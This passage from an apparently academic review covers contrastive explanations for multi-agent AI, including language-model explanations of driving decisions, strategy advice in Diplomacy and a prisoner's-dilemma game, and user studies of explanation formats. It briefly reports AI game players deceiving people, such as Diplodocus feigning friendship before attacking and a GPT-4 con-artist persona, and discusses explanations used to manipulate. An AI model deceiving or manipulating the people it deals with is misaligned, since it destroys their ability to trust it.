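A later program, AXIS, comes from much of the same team and replaces the random futures with a few chosen ones. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, give a language model the passenger's question and a text description of the scene. The model can then send a simulator four kinds of query:

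- remove a vehicle
- add a vehicle
- make a vehicle do something else from a certain time
- look up what a vehicle was doing at a certain time.

When a query changes the scene, the vehicles respond by planning their own way through the new situation. The model receives the result as text and writes a provisional explanation. After at most ten rounds, it condenses the findings into a final answer.

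In the paper's example, vehicle 0 is the automated car, vehicle 1 has cut in front of it, and vehicle 2 is waiting at a junction. The passenger asks why vehicle 0 moved to the left lane, and the model sends these queries:

| Query | Result | Model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Remove vehicle 1 | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1 |
| Look up vehicle 1 | It was moving into the right lane | It was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
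| Keep vehicle 0 in its lane | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient |
| Look up vehicle 2 | It was giving way | It had no influence |

The final answer is that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1's earlier lane change had blocked its path and slowed it down. Removing vehicle 1 showed only that its presence mattered, and the next two queries helped show why. The model ruled out vehicle 2 just by looking up what it was doing. That is a reasonable guess, but a better test would be to remove vehicle 2 and check whether vehicle 0 still changes lanes.

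AXIS has no rule for making answers minimal and relies on instructions to the model. According to the 2025 version of the paper, the researchers told the smallest model to be "as short and concise as possible" and the others to be "concise and clear". They chose these instructions after trial runs with two of the models. Asking for brevity made the small model's explanations more correct and the large model's less correct.

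### Better answers, according to another model

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten simulated scenarios with up to five vehicles. Five involved ordinary driving, two had another driver who behaved irrationally, and three had vehicles hidden from view. Five language models answered 22 questions about the scenarios, both with AXIS and with only a description of the scene.

The evaluator was another language model, Claude 3.5. It rated each answer's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the researchers' own account of the scenario. It also used each answer to predict the car's goal and next action, with four options for each. The table shows the scores without and with AXIS, with the paper's prediction rates converted to numbers of correct answers:

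| Model | Correctness | Goals (of 22) | Next actions (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 13 → 16 | 13 → 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 11 → 16 | 13 → 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 10 → 14 | 6 → 14 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 12 → 15 | 13 → 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 11 → 11 | 13 → 11 |

Correctness rose for every model. Gyevnár and colleagues report increases of 7.7 to 17.8%, but the scores in their table imply about 7 to 21%. Goal prediction improved for four models by 24 to 46% in relative terms, which is only three to five more correct answers out of 22. Action prediction fell for three models. Without an explanation, the evaluator got about 12 of 22 right on both tasks, so several of the explanations helped it little or not at all.

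The comparison also favours AXIS because the model wrote an explanation in every round and the researchers used the round that the evaluator had rated highest, whereas the models without AXIS had only one attempt. The 2025 version also gives average scores over all rounds, for each model in each scenario. On those averages, AXIS improved correctness in 27 of the 50 cases and reduced it in 23. It improved correctness in 18 of 25 cases in ordinary traffic, but in only 9 of 25 when drivers were irrational or hidden. These averages may underrate the final answers because they include early rounds, when the model had run few tests.

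Gyevnár and colleagues saw the same weakness when they read the explanations. In one scenario, a car stops at a junction as if to let others pass, then drives straight on and hits the automated car. The models seemed to treat every driver as sensible, so they never tested what happens when one isn't. In the scenarios with hidden vehicles, they either missed the hidden vehicle or treated all the other vehicles as hidden, although the instructions stated that some might be. Much stronger models have since replaced all five and may handle these cases better.

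### What a language model can judge

The evaluator's ratings are a poor guide to how long an explanation should be. Besides correctness, the evaluator rated how complete, satisfying, detailed and trustworthy each explanation was, and these ratings fell for three of the five models when they used AXIS. It often gave lower ratings to explanations that omitted raw data such as exact times and distances. But people might not want such data, and the researchers had instructed the models not to include raw lists of positions and actions. The ratings fell most for Llama, which had been instructed to be brief.

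On the prediction tasks, however, longer answers seemed to do harm. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, mentioned so many causes that they confused the evaluator, which they compare to cognitive overload in people. But the explanations from DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, led to the fewest correct action predictions. The models also differed in much more than the length of their answers, so this result only hints that shorter answers help. The evaluator was a language model, and Gyevnár and colleagues recommend a study with human participants.

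### Does the answer match the simulations?

An explanation from AXIS is faithful if the simulator reproduces how the car decides and the text accurately reports the simulation results. Reproducing the car's decisions was easy because the tests took place entirely in simulation. The correctness ratings do not show whether the text reported the results accurately, because the evaluator compared it with the researchers' account of the scenario rather than with the results of the model's queries.

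The answers about the lane change show how the two can diverge. According to the researchers, vehicle 0 overtook because vehicle 1 would have slowed it down. In nearly the same scene, CEMA also found that the main benefit was a shorter trip. Yet with AXIS, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 both first said the car changed lanes to avoid a "potential conflict" with vehicle 1, and mentioned speed only afterwards. A passenger could conclude that the car moved mainly for safety, when it did so mostly to save time. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the car had changed lanes "exclusively" to avoid vehicle 1. The two tests it cited show that the lane change depended on vehicle 1, but they don't rule out other reasons.

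Condensing many results into one answer can also lose some of them. In one round, Llama removed a vehicle it had not tested before, then based its explanation on that result alone. The quality mostly recovered in the next round. CEMA avoids this error by using a conventional program to turn its causes into sentences. Gyevnar and colleagues had considered comparing CEMA with an early version of ChatGPT, but they found ChatGPT's answers inconsistent and only sometimes correct, so the study with 200 people tested no explanations written by a language model.

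Even an accurate report of a simulation can sound too certain. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) uses simulation to estimate what would have happened if human safety drivers had not taken over from automated cars. It warns that such simulations show what could have happened rather than exactly what would have, because people's reactions vary, and it suggests giving a probability for each outcome. AXIS runs only one simulation per query, so it can't tell a passenger that the other driver would probably have yielded but might not have. *XMind* (2026), which describes a driving system based on a language model, also cites research on how hard it is to predict the results of alternative actions.

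Without a simulator, the answer depends even more on the language model. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) includes instructions for a model to watch a video of an accident, then write a what-if question and answer it. The answer can be plausible, but the video shows only what did happen.

### Who broke the rules?

After a collision, people also want to know who was at fault. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Accountability*, tested whether explanations help with this, and Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, describes the experiment in detail. The participants, 101 people in the United Kingdom, imagined that they were passengers in an automated car. They looked at sequences of pictures showing normal driving, near misses, collisions and encounters with emergency vehicles. Each of four groups read a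 different type of explanation:

- "Why" explanations gave the reason for the car's action.
- "Why not" explanations gave the reason it didn't do something else.
- "What if" explanations gave the outcome of another action.
- "What" explanations only described what the car was doing.

Everyone then took a 30-question quiz without explanations. They had to identify who had broken the rules, predict the car's next action and choose the statement that best described a situation. They also rated the explanations they had read on a scale of 1 to 5.

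| Type of explanation | Quiz score (of 30) | Rating of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why not | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| What if | 15.5 | 3.25 |
| What | 16.1 | 2.83 |

The "why not" group did significantly better than every other group on the questions about who had broken the rules. In the collision scenarios, it beat the "what" and "what if" groups but not the "why" group. In the emergency scenarios, it beat all three.

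The collision result may have little to do with contrast. Omeiza wrote the explanations by hand from templates, and the "why not" template for collisions contained more information. It gave the reason the car hadn't reacted in time and stated the relevant traffic rule emphatically, which would help people identify the rule-breaker. The emergency scenarios are better evidence that the contrast itself helped. Their "why" and "why not" templates called for the same content, the circumstances and a justification, and the "why not" group still did significantly better (p < 0.001).

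The "why" group rated its explanations significantly higher than the "why not" group did, although it scored lower on the quiz. As in the Social Security experiment, people's ratings were a poor measure of what they had learned. Trust did not improve in any group and mostly declined. Some participants mentioned the collisions they had just seen, and several who understood that the car followed the rules still worried about what it would do when other drivers didn't.

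In the collisions that participants learned from, someone else broke the rules and caused the crash, and the "why not" template for these collisions included a statement of why the automated car was right. The study therefore doesn't show whether such explanations would help people notice when the automated car is at fault. In a real crash, the car's own explanation could also be wrong. Omeiza mentions a problem posed by the International Telecommunication Union, in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl and there are no witnesses. Investigators would need a faithful explanation of what the car observed and which rules it followed.

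They would also need to vary the facts. In an example from *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023), a truck hides a pedestrian who is crossing against the signal, and a roadside system wrongly warns the automated car of a cyclist. An investigator deciding how much to blame the car could ask whether it would have acted differently if the warning had been correct. An explanation that the pedestrian crossed against the signal would be short and true but would leave out the faulty warning.

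## Diplomacy and a prisoner's-dilemma game: advising a human player

A player in a strategy game makes the decisions, unlike a passenger in an automated car, who can only ask about them. When a program recommends a move, the player may want to know why it is better than another one and how it will affect rivals who could still become allies. Orner and colleagues designed explanations for this situation and tested them in two games, one without messages and one that consists almost entirely of messages.

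### Why a move is also a message

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A well-known example is the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players each control a European power before the First World War. A player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Everyone writes their orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can support another unit's move, even if that unit is another player's.

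*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) shows how Diplomacy players can become temporary allies. If France moves into Burgundy with support from Marseilles, it has two units against Germany's one and takes the province. Italy can prevent this by attacking Marseilles, which cuts off the support. Germany therefore needs Italy's help this turn, although only one of them can win the game.

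Orner and colleagues used no-press Diplomacy, in which players can't send messages and instead communicate through their orders. According to *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), a player can propose an alliance by supporting someone's unit, and even an illegal order can serve as a signal.

These signals can mislead. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) distinguishes cheap talk, in which the sender gives up nothing and makes no commitment, from signalling that is credible because the sender gives something up. Many friendly orders in Diplomacy are close to cheap talk. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the expert player Markus Zijlstra on a game against Diplodocus, Meta's AI player. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which looked like an act of war, but then repeatedly supported his units for no tactical reason. Zijlstra began to cooperate and left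 himself a little open, and Diplodocus immediately launched "a crippling attack".

The other game, Communicate Out of Prison, resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Three suspects in a robbery exchange private messages for four rounds, then simultaneously declare each of the others innocent or guilty. If everyone declares everyone innocent, each gets five years in prison, and if everyone accuses everyone, each gets 20. If two protect each other and accuse the third, those two go free and the third gets 20 years. The language model GPT-4 played the suspects, using three personalities: a con artist, a selfish but fairly honest politician, and a trusting "simple person".

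Orner and colleagues call accusing both other players a dominant strategy, meaning it is always at least as good as any other declaration. But it worked badly in practice: the con artist accused both in 31 of 40 games and received 660 years in total, compared with 140 for the politician and 120 for the simple person.

### What a move is worth to everyone

The main method estimates what a move is worth to each player, not only to the one who makes it. The program fixes the advised player's move, draws everyone else's moves from their policies and evaluates the resulting position for each player. It does this many times and averages the results. For player j, the expected utility of a move a is

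U_j(a) = E[R_j + γV_j(s′)]

where R_j is j's immediate reward, s′ is the next position, V_j(s′) is the estimated value of that position to j, and γ makes later rewards count for less. In the prison game, the result is simply a number of years. Values in Diplomacy are harder to interpret, so the program can convert them to standard scores. It subtracts the player's average across simulations in which everyone moves freely, then divides by the standard deviation.

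In one example, Austria attacks Venice and helps Turkey keep Italy out of Constantinople. The display shows a score of −0.30 for Italy and 0.04 for Turkey for this move. Italy's expected loss is about a third of the normal variation from one simulated turn to the next. Turkey's gain may be just noise, since an average of 200 standard scores is typically off by about 0.07.

Orner and colleagues also treat these values as a guide to what the move communicates, in this case hostility to Italy and friendliness to Turkey. This works when a move's message matches its effect. But the pointless support orders that won Zijlstra over would hardly have changed anyone's utility, unless the value estimate accounted for past orders. A player who relied on the scores could miss such a signal or not think to send one.

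### What the others will probably do

The second method shows each other player's most common action in simulations where the advised player makes the move. In Diplomacy, these actions appear as arrows on the map.

Because all players move at once, the arrows are not replies to Austria's move. The simulated players choose their orders from the current position without seeing Austria's orders, so their arrows should be the same for every move Austria considers, apart from random variation. The program accounts for later responses only through its estimate of the next position's value.

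The arrows can also make the future look too certain, because the program picks each player's most common action separately. If each of the other six players takes that action 60% of the time, all six do so in fewer than 5% of cases.

To find a probable outcome in the prison game, Orner and colleagues had GPT-4 always choose the most likely next word. In one test, this led to an outcome that never occurred when they allowed the usual randomness, so they left this method out of their study of the game.

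### Who is a friend

The third method, shared interests correlation analysis, measures how far two players' fortunes rise and fall together. The program simulates the game many times with everyone moving freely, then calculates the correlation between each pair of players' utilities. Suppose four simulations give these results:

| Simulation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
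| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Each player's average is 2.5. A's differences from the average are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and C's are −1.5, −0.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The products of these pairs add up to 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 4. Each player's squared differences add up to 5, so the correlation between A and C is 4/√(5 × 5) = 0.8. B's differences are A's with the signs reversed, so the correlation between A and B is −5/5 = −1. C therefore looks like a natural ally for A and B like an enemy.

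The correlation between A's and C's utilities doesn't show that they can help each other, because both may benefit when B does badly. A correlation of zero is also not neutral in Diplomacy, which *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes as a zero-sum game. If seven players' utilities always add up to the same total and vary equally, the average correlation between two players must be −1/6. A power with a correlation of −0.1 is therefore a better prospect than average, even though it may look slightly hostile.

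To check the correlations against human judgement, Orner and colleagues asked a strong player and an intermediate one to name up to two friends and two enemies in each of 30 positions. They scored how near the top of the program's ranking these choices came, with 1 as a perfect score. For enemies, the ranking scored 0.74 with the strong player and 0.81 with the intermediate one, compared with about 0.55 for random rankings. For friends, it scored 0.78 with the intermediate player but only 0.66 with the strong one, not far above the 0.58 for a random ranking. The program is therefore better at identifying enemies than at finding the friends a strong player would choose.

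### Two moves side by side

In the Diplomacy study, the full display had a map with arrows and two heatmaps, one of utilities and one of correlations. Each heatmap was a row of coloured cells, one per country, with a number in each cell. The explanation was contrastive because participants saw both a strategy (the fact) and an alternative with a lower expected utility (the foil).

Only the utilities and the player's own arrows differ between the two strategies. The correlations and the other players' arrows describe the position, so Lipton's difference condition would exclude them. They still help the player interpret the utilities, since a move that hurts Italy is more attractive if Italy is an enemy than if it could be an ally.

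The explanation is long if length is measured by the number of values and arrows. Two strategies and seven countries give 14 utilities, and Austria has six correlations with other powers, before counting any arrows. Orner and colleagues don't try to shorten the explanation or test which values would be sufficient. A shorter version could show only the largest differences between the two strategies' utilities.

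A person may name a foil by asking only why the army in Paris didn't go elsewhere, but changing that one order could leave other units supporting a move that no longer happens. The program therefore samples complete sets of orders from the agent's policy and keeps those that include the requested change. It then picks the set with the best combination of similarity to the original and expected utility, so the person gets a serious alternative.

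### How people's answers changed

Orner and colleagues recruited 26 people who knew the rules of Diplomacy and analysed the answers of 23. Each person saw three positions, each with a different display. Before and after seeing each display, they rated how willing they were to choose each strategy and how well they understood the strategies' effects on allies and enemies.

| Change after the display | Others' probable actions | Utilities and correlations | Combined |
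|---|---|---|---|
| More willing to choose the stronger strategy | 57% | 65% | 65% |
| Less willing to choose the stronger strategy | 17% | 9% | 0% |
| Less willing to choose the weaker strategy | 52% | 43% | 57% |
| More willing to choose the weaker strategy | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| Higher rating of own understanding | 23% | 36% | 41% |
| Lower rating of own understanding | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The changes were significant for every display and question, except for understanding when people saw only the others' probable actions. But the displays can't be ranked from these results, because the percentages represent so few people. In the row for higher understanding, 23% is five people and 41% is nine.

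People rated the combined display highest on detail, completeness, satisfaction and every other property except simplicity. Orner and colleagues note that the sample was too small to detect significant differences on any single property. The ratings suggest that these players would accept more complexity for more information, but they were enthusiasts for a complicated game, and other people may be less willing.

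For the prison game, the researchers recruited 38 graduate students in computer science and analysed the answers of 33. Participants read one to three conversations and compared two messages that a suspect could send next. After they saw each player's expected years in prison and the correlation, labelled "friendliness", 73% of answers about which message was better moved towards the stronger one, and 5% moved away from it. Of the answers about which other suspect was more friendly and trustworthy, 59% moved in the expected direction and 9% moved the other way. Self-rated understanding of the messages' influence rose in 30% of cases and fell in about 8%.

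### Understanding or following the score

Orner and colleagues conclude that the explanations improve performance at the strategic level. But no participant continued the game from any of the positions, so the studies measured only whether people's answers moved towards the option the system valued more. Because the utilities show which option that is, someone can switch to it without understanding why it is better.

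A test with GPT-4 shows that using the explanations takes little understanding. Without an explanation, the model picked whichever message came first in 291 of 300 choices, so it showed almost no preference between the messages themselves. When given the utilities and correlations, it could compare two numbers, and it picked the higher-valued message in 275 of 300 choices.

The question about friendliness in the prison game has the same weakness. In one conversation, participants saw friendliness scores of −0.484 for B and 0.484 for C, and then had to judge whether B was more trustworthy and friendly than C. They could read the answer about friendliness from the scores, but the scores are weak evidence of trustworthiness, since two suspects' sentences can rise and fall together even if one of them is lying.

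The best evidence that people weren't merely complying comes from the display that showed only the other players' probable actions. It contained no utilities, yet 57% of people became more willing to choose the stronger strategy. They may have worked out for themselves how well each strategy would do against those actions, but they may also have taken a hint from the questionnaire, which called the stronger strategy "the original strategy" and the weaker one "Dan's new strategy".

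The studies had no group that saw an uninformative display, so some people may have changed their answers just because they had a second chance to think. The researchers also excluded the five students who said they didn't understand the explanations of the prison game, so the results would probably be worse for a wider public. Swapping the two strategies' utilities in some positions would be a good test of whether people understood the game or just followed the score. People who understood the game should object at least some of the time, while people who followed the score would choose the worse move.

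In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) measured the results of advice in live play by giving 41 players suggested moves and messages during 12 games of Diplomacy. Players gained slightly more supply centres on turns with both kinds of advice than on turns with none. But the program gave no reasons, and it sometimes suggested a hostile move against a country the player wanted as an ally. A row of utilities for all seven countries would have made that conflict visible.

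### The policies behind the numbers

All three methods must know or assume how the other players choose their moves. In the prison game, Orner and colleagues ran the simulations with the same secret personality descriptions that the suspects used. The friendliness scores therefore gave participants information that no player in the game had and that a real adviser would have to guess. In Diplomacy, a neural network supplied the policies, and its predictions may be wrong for human opponents, particularly those planning a betrayal.

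An adviser could try to learn a rival's policy by watching the rival play. In *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), twelve language models observed hidden game-playing programs, designed opponents to test them and then wrote a copy of each. Depending on the model, the average difference from the hidden program's behaviour was 34 to 72% smaller for the copies than for a simple starter program. The hidden programs didn't change while the models studied them, but a human rival may adapt or deliberately mislead the adviser.

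When players can talk, an adviser can also use utilities to ask what a rival would gain by lying. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, calculate three differences for a proposal in Diplomacy. Suppose Italy asks France to make a certain move and promises a move in return:

- The bait is what France gains by accepting if Italy keeps its promise. If France's position is worth 8 when it accepts and 5 when it sticks to its own plan, the bait is 3.
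- The switch is what France loses if it accepts and Italy breaks the promise. If France's position is then worth only 1, the switch is 8 − 1 = 7.
- The edge is what a dishonest Italy gains when France accepts. If Italy's secret plan is worth 9 to Italy when France accepts and 4 when it doesn't, the edge is 5.

A trained classifier combines these numbers with the text of the message. Tested on 1,000 messages from human games, it flagged 19 of the 80 lies and only one true message. It mostly missed lies that contained no explicit proposal, such as false excuses. Wongkamjan and colleagues want to use the warnings to make players stop and think, but have not tested them in live games. The three differences would make a much shorter explanation than two heatmaps and a map, and they address why someone might be lying rather than offering a fair deal, which players in these games often want to know.

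### What an explanation gives away

Orner and colleagues' displays are for the player who is choosing a move. If Italy saw Austria's display before the orders were final, it would learn about the attack on Venice. Even afterwards, Italy would learn from the correlations which countries Austria's adviser regards as possible allies. Kraus and colleagues treat disclosing other people's preferences as a privacy issue, but among competitors it can also make someone lose the game.

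Keeping explanations short may do little to protect an agent's private information if a rival can ask for many of them. *A Game-theoretic Understanding of Repeated Explanations in ML Models* (2022) models an adversary who uses repeated explanations to extract private information about a system. Contrastive questions seem well suited to this. If each answer gives the utilities of the fact and the foil, a rival who names every possible foil learns how the agent ranks all its options. Such knowledge can help the rival win. Rahmani and colleagues found that having a copy of an opponent's program helped language models, especially weaker ones, write a program to beat it.

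Software agents can leak information in the same way when they explain themselves to each other. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that if one agent explains its utilities to another, the explanation may spread before anyone removes the sensitive parts. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers companies, such as car insurers, that don't want competitors to copy their models. It proposes partial explanations, designed so customers who act on them don't end up worse off.

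A partial explanation can also be used to manipulate someone. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes explanations as a tool for agreement when parties cooperate, for deception when they are adversaries, and for both in mixed situations. Austria could truthfully tell Turkey that it moved towards Constantinople to keep Italy out, without mentioning that the move also put an Austrian army next to Turkish territory. A method that looks for the fewest sufficient reasons might leave out the one Turkey most needs to hear.

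Sometimes an agent can inform a friend without informing an enemy. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, study how an agent can do this through its actions. In their example, factories A and B each hold two packages, and a truck has to deliver two of the four. A friendly observer can tell which factory a package came from, but an enemy can't. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friend is left with four possible pairs. If it takes both from factory A, the friend knows exactly which packages they are. The enemy is left with six possible pairs in both cases.

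An explanation could work the same way by referring to something only an ally knows. But the truck's plan depends on knowing what each observer can see, and on the friend seeing more than the enemy. In no-press Diplomacy, all players see the same orders, so Italy also sees any order that reassures Turkey.

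## Experiments on whether contrastive explanations help people decide

The Diplomacy study showed which strategy people leaned towards, but not whether they would choose better next time without the display. Experiments on contrastive explanations can measure at least five different things:

- preference, or which explanation people would rather have
- felt understanding, or how well people think they understand a decision
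- prediction, or whether people can tell what an agent will do or what it is trying to achieve
- joint decisions, or how well people decide with the system's help
- retained skill, or how well they decide once the help is gone.

An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Most studies use only one or two, and most of those that test the contrast directly involve a single agent.

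### What people prefer and think they understand

People sometimes want to ask about a whole course of action instead of a single move. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for such questions. In the paper's example, an agent has to cross a grid with traps, a forest and a monster that moves towards it. Someone might ask why the agent goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up.

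To construct the foil, the program adds a bonus to the value of the actions the person mentioned:

Q_f(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Here Q is what the agent has learned, Q_I is the bonus, and Q_f determines what the agent does in the foil. The bonus shrinks as the agent moves away from its starting point, so the agent follows the person's route at first and gradually returns to its own policy. It can also leave the route if another action yields more reward in the long run. The program then simulates both courses of action and reports only the consequences that differ.

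In a pilot study, 82 people saw pairs of example explanations, picked the one that better helped them understand the agent, and gave their reasons. They tended to favour explanations that covered the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. Some examples were contrastive and others listed all the consequences, but the reported reasons concern length, amount of information, scope and time horizon, so the study does not show whether people liked the contrast itself. Van der Waa and colleagues also point out that the best next move was usually obvious, which may have made explanations of single moves seem trivial.

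Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the forms directly in a larger survey, *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, analysing responses from 698 people in the United States. Each person read about one of six automated decisions, such as a refused loan or a film recommendation, and ranked six explanations of it. A complete explanation listed all the factors, a counterfactual one was also included, and two others described similar cases with the same result. The remaining two were contrastive. One compared the person with somebody who had got the opposite result, and the other with their own past, when the result had been different. The comparison with the past answers Miller's other question, "why this now, but that last time?"

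Overall, people ranked the complete explanation highest for preference, trust, usefulness, detail and how well it helped them understand, but the order varied by situation. For the refused loan, people favoured the counterfactual explanation and the comparison with a successful applicant. When a driving app predicted a late arrival, they rated a comparison with an earlier trip without snow about as highly as the complete explanation. Ahn and colleagues write in their discussion that contrastive explanations were less effective in time-sensitive situations and for outcomes like winning or losing, but their results for the late arrival and the loan suggest the opposite.

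People also found it harder to separate important from unimportant information in the complete explanation, yet they thought it helped them most to understand the decision. This may be why people can find a short explanation easier, as they did in the meeting-scheduling study, and still want a longer one. A few participants objected to any comparison with other people, which is a problem for explanations of group decisions because these often have to mention what someone else would gain or lose.

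These are all opinions about imagined decisions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) also measured behaviour, in an experiment where 286 people answered questions about short texts with suggestions from a virtual agent. One group got an explanation that named the second most likely answer and described how the text would have to change to make that answer the most likely. People rated this explanation significantly higher for explainability than a table of probabilities. But none of the seven kinds of explanation in the study changed how readily people followed the agent's suggestions. People who gave higher ratings for explainability tended to answer more questions correctly, but this could be because people who find a task easy also find its explanations clear.

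### The cost of keeping the contrast in mind

A contrastive explanation is shorter because it leaves out what the person already knows, so the person has to supply that part from memory. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested whether the shorter explanation is worth that effort. Participants first memorised how a player called Alice moves through a maze. She goes up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, and she stays put if something blocks her way. They then had to predict the moves of another player, Bob.

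Each explanation was a decision tree, a diagram of yes-or-no questions about Bob's position that lead to an answer. Every answer in a complete tree was a move, while a contrastive tree gave a move only where Bob's differed from Alice's and otherwise said "same as Alice". Explanation length means the size of the tree. Small trees had four or five possible answers and were three questions deep, while large ones had nine or ten answers and were five questions deep.

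Narayanan and colleagues analysed the results of 51 people. Each of them used both kinds of tree in every combination of sizes:

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct predictions (complete / contrastive) | Faster | Felt easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% / 80% | No significant difference | Complete |
| Small | Large | 83% / 72% | Complete | Complete |
| Large | Large | 90% / 80% | Complete | No significant difference |
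| Large | Small | 84% / 92% | No significant difference | No significant difference |

None of the differences in accuracy between the complete and contrastive trees were significant. When the complete tree was the same size or smaller, it was faster to use, felt easier, or both. When the contrastive tree was much smaller, it was no faster to use and felt no easier, so its smaller size seems only to have offset the extra work of using a contrastive tree.

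Someone who reaches "same as Alice" still has to recall her rule, check whether the position is above or below 10, and look for an obstacle, whereas a complete tree gives the action directly, such as "go left". About half of the contrastive questions ended in "same as Alice". Almost everyone passed a memory test on the rule, so the problem was probably the effort of applying it rather than forgetting it. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this extra mental load only as a possible cause. Comparing response times for the two kinds of answer would help test that explanation.

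The result may not apply to ordinary "why not?" questions. Participants had learned Alice's rule a few minutes earlier, whereas a person who asks why a car didn't stay in its lane already has the foil in mind. The trees also described everything Bob would do, without giving reasons. And 36 of the 87 participants failed the practice questions, so the results describe only people who are fairly comfortable with decision trees. But the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a shorter explanation takes less work, particularly if a program picks a foil that the person hadn't thought of.

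One way to reduce the load is to put the foil on the screen, as Amitai and colleagues do in their videos of where a driving agent's best and second-best actions lead. The method works only if the two paths look different. When the researchers picked situations in which the agent valued its two best actions very differently, the agent usually returned to its original path straight after the second-best action, and the two paths were almost identical. They therefore compared the situations that the agent reached seven steps later:

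importance = |V(s_fact) − V(s_foil)|

where V is the value the agent assigns to each situation.

In the study where each person tried the videos, reward bars and a combination of the two, 57% ranked the videos alone first, although people got only 40% of the answers right with them, compared with 63% with the combination. Satisfaction and confidence did not differ significantly between the formats in either study. *GANterfactual-RL* describes a similar gap. Its counterfactual images helped people understand what different game-playing agents were trying to do, but people were not satisfied with them. In both cases, people only had to work out what an agent was like, not make a decision with its help.

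### Predicting the person's mistake

When people do have to decide, the most useful foil may be the mistake they are about to make. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts this mistake and explains why its recommendation is better.

The task was to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for a fictional person. For example, Natalie is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The system scores each exercise by how well it fits her fitness level, her goals and her preferences:

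score = wᵀg(x, y)

Here x describes Natalie, y describes the exercise, g measures how well they match on each aspect, and w gives each aspect's weight. The researchers estimated two sets of weights from the same kind of data, one from an exercise expert's rankings and the other from the choices of ordinary people who had no help.

Suppose the expert's weights give pilates 4 points for flexibility and 1 for muscle, and give resistance training 1 and 3. Pilates wins 5 to 4, so the system recommends it, and it becomes the fact. If ordinary people give flexibility half as much weight, resistance training wins 3.5 to 3, so the system expects Natalie's adviser to choose resistance training and uses that as the foil.

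To find the reasons, the program subtracts one option's points from the other's, using the expert's weights for both. Pilates is 3 points better for flexibility and 2 points worse for muscle. GPT-4 turns these differences into a short text, which recommends pilates for its effect on flexibility but mentions that resistance training may build more muscle. The text also presents resistance training as the choice that many people would make. Reward decomposition uses the same subtraction. The length of the explanation is the number of aspects on which the options differ. The program doesn't test whether fewer would be enough, so the explanation may not be minimal. But the explanation does include the aspects on which the foil is better, which the team-formation program described earlier leaves out.

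Buçinca and colleagues tested the system on 628 people in five groups. Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. One group got no help. Another got a recommendation with a full explanation, which listed everything in its favour. The other three got contrastive explanations, in which the foil was the predicted one, a random one or the person's own answer. People in the last group had to answer before they saw the recommendation.

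| Help received | Followed wrong recommendations | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32% |
| Full explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 54% | 41% |
| Contrastive, own answer as foil | 59% | 43% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 58% | 47% |

People who had seen explanations with the predicted foil did significantly better on the final questions than people who had seen full explanations (p = 0.02). On the 14 questions with help, the two groups did about equally well, with 56% correct for the predicted foil and 58% for full explanations. People who had seen full explanations did not do significantly better on the final questions than people who had received no help. This is the strongest evidence that a contrastive explanation can teach people something they can use without the system.

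The gain is small, though. Eight percentage points on a five-question test is less than half a question, and the researchers didn't retest the participants later. They removed people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but only from the groups with AI help. This may exaggerate the benefit of AI help, but it shouldn't affect the comparison between the kinds of explanation.

The choice of foil seems to have mattered more than the contrastive form. With a random foil, people did barely better than with a full explanation. The difference between the predicted and the random foil was not quite significant (p = 0.09), perhaps because even a random exercise suited the fictional person in some way. With the predicted foil, people also learn which tempting answer is wrong. A full explanation that ended with a warning about the most common mistake might have taught them just as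 much, but the experiment didn't test this.

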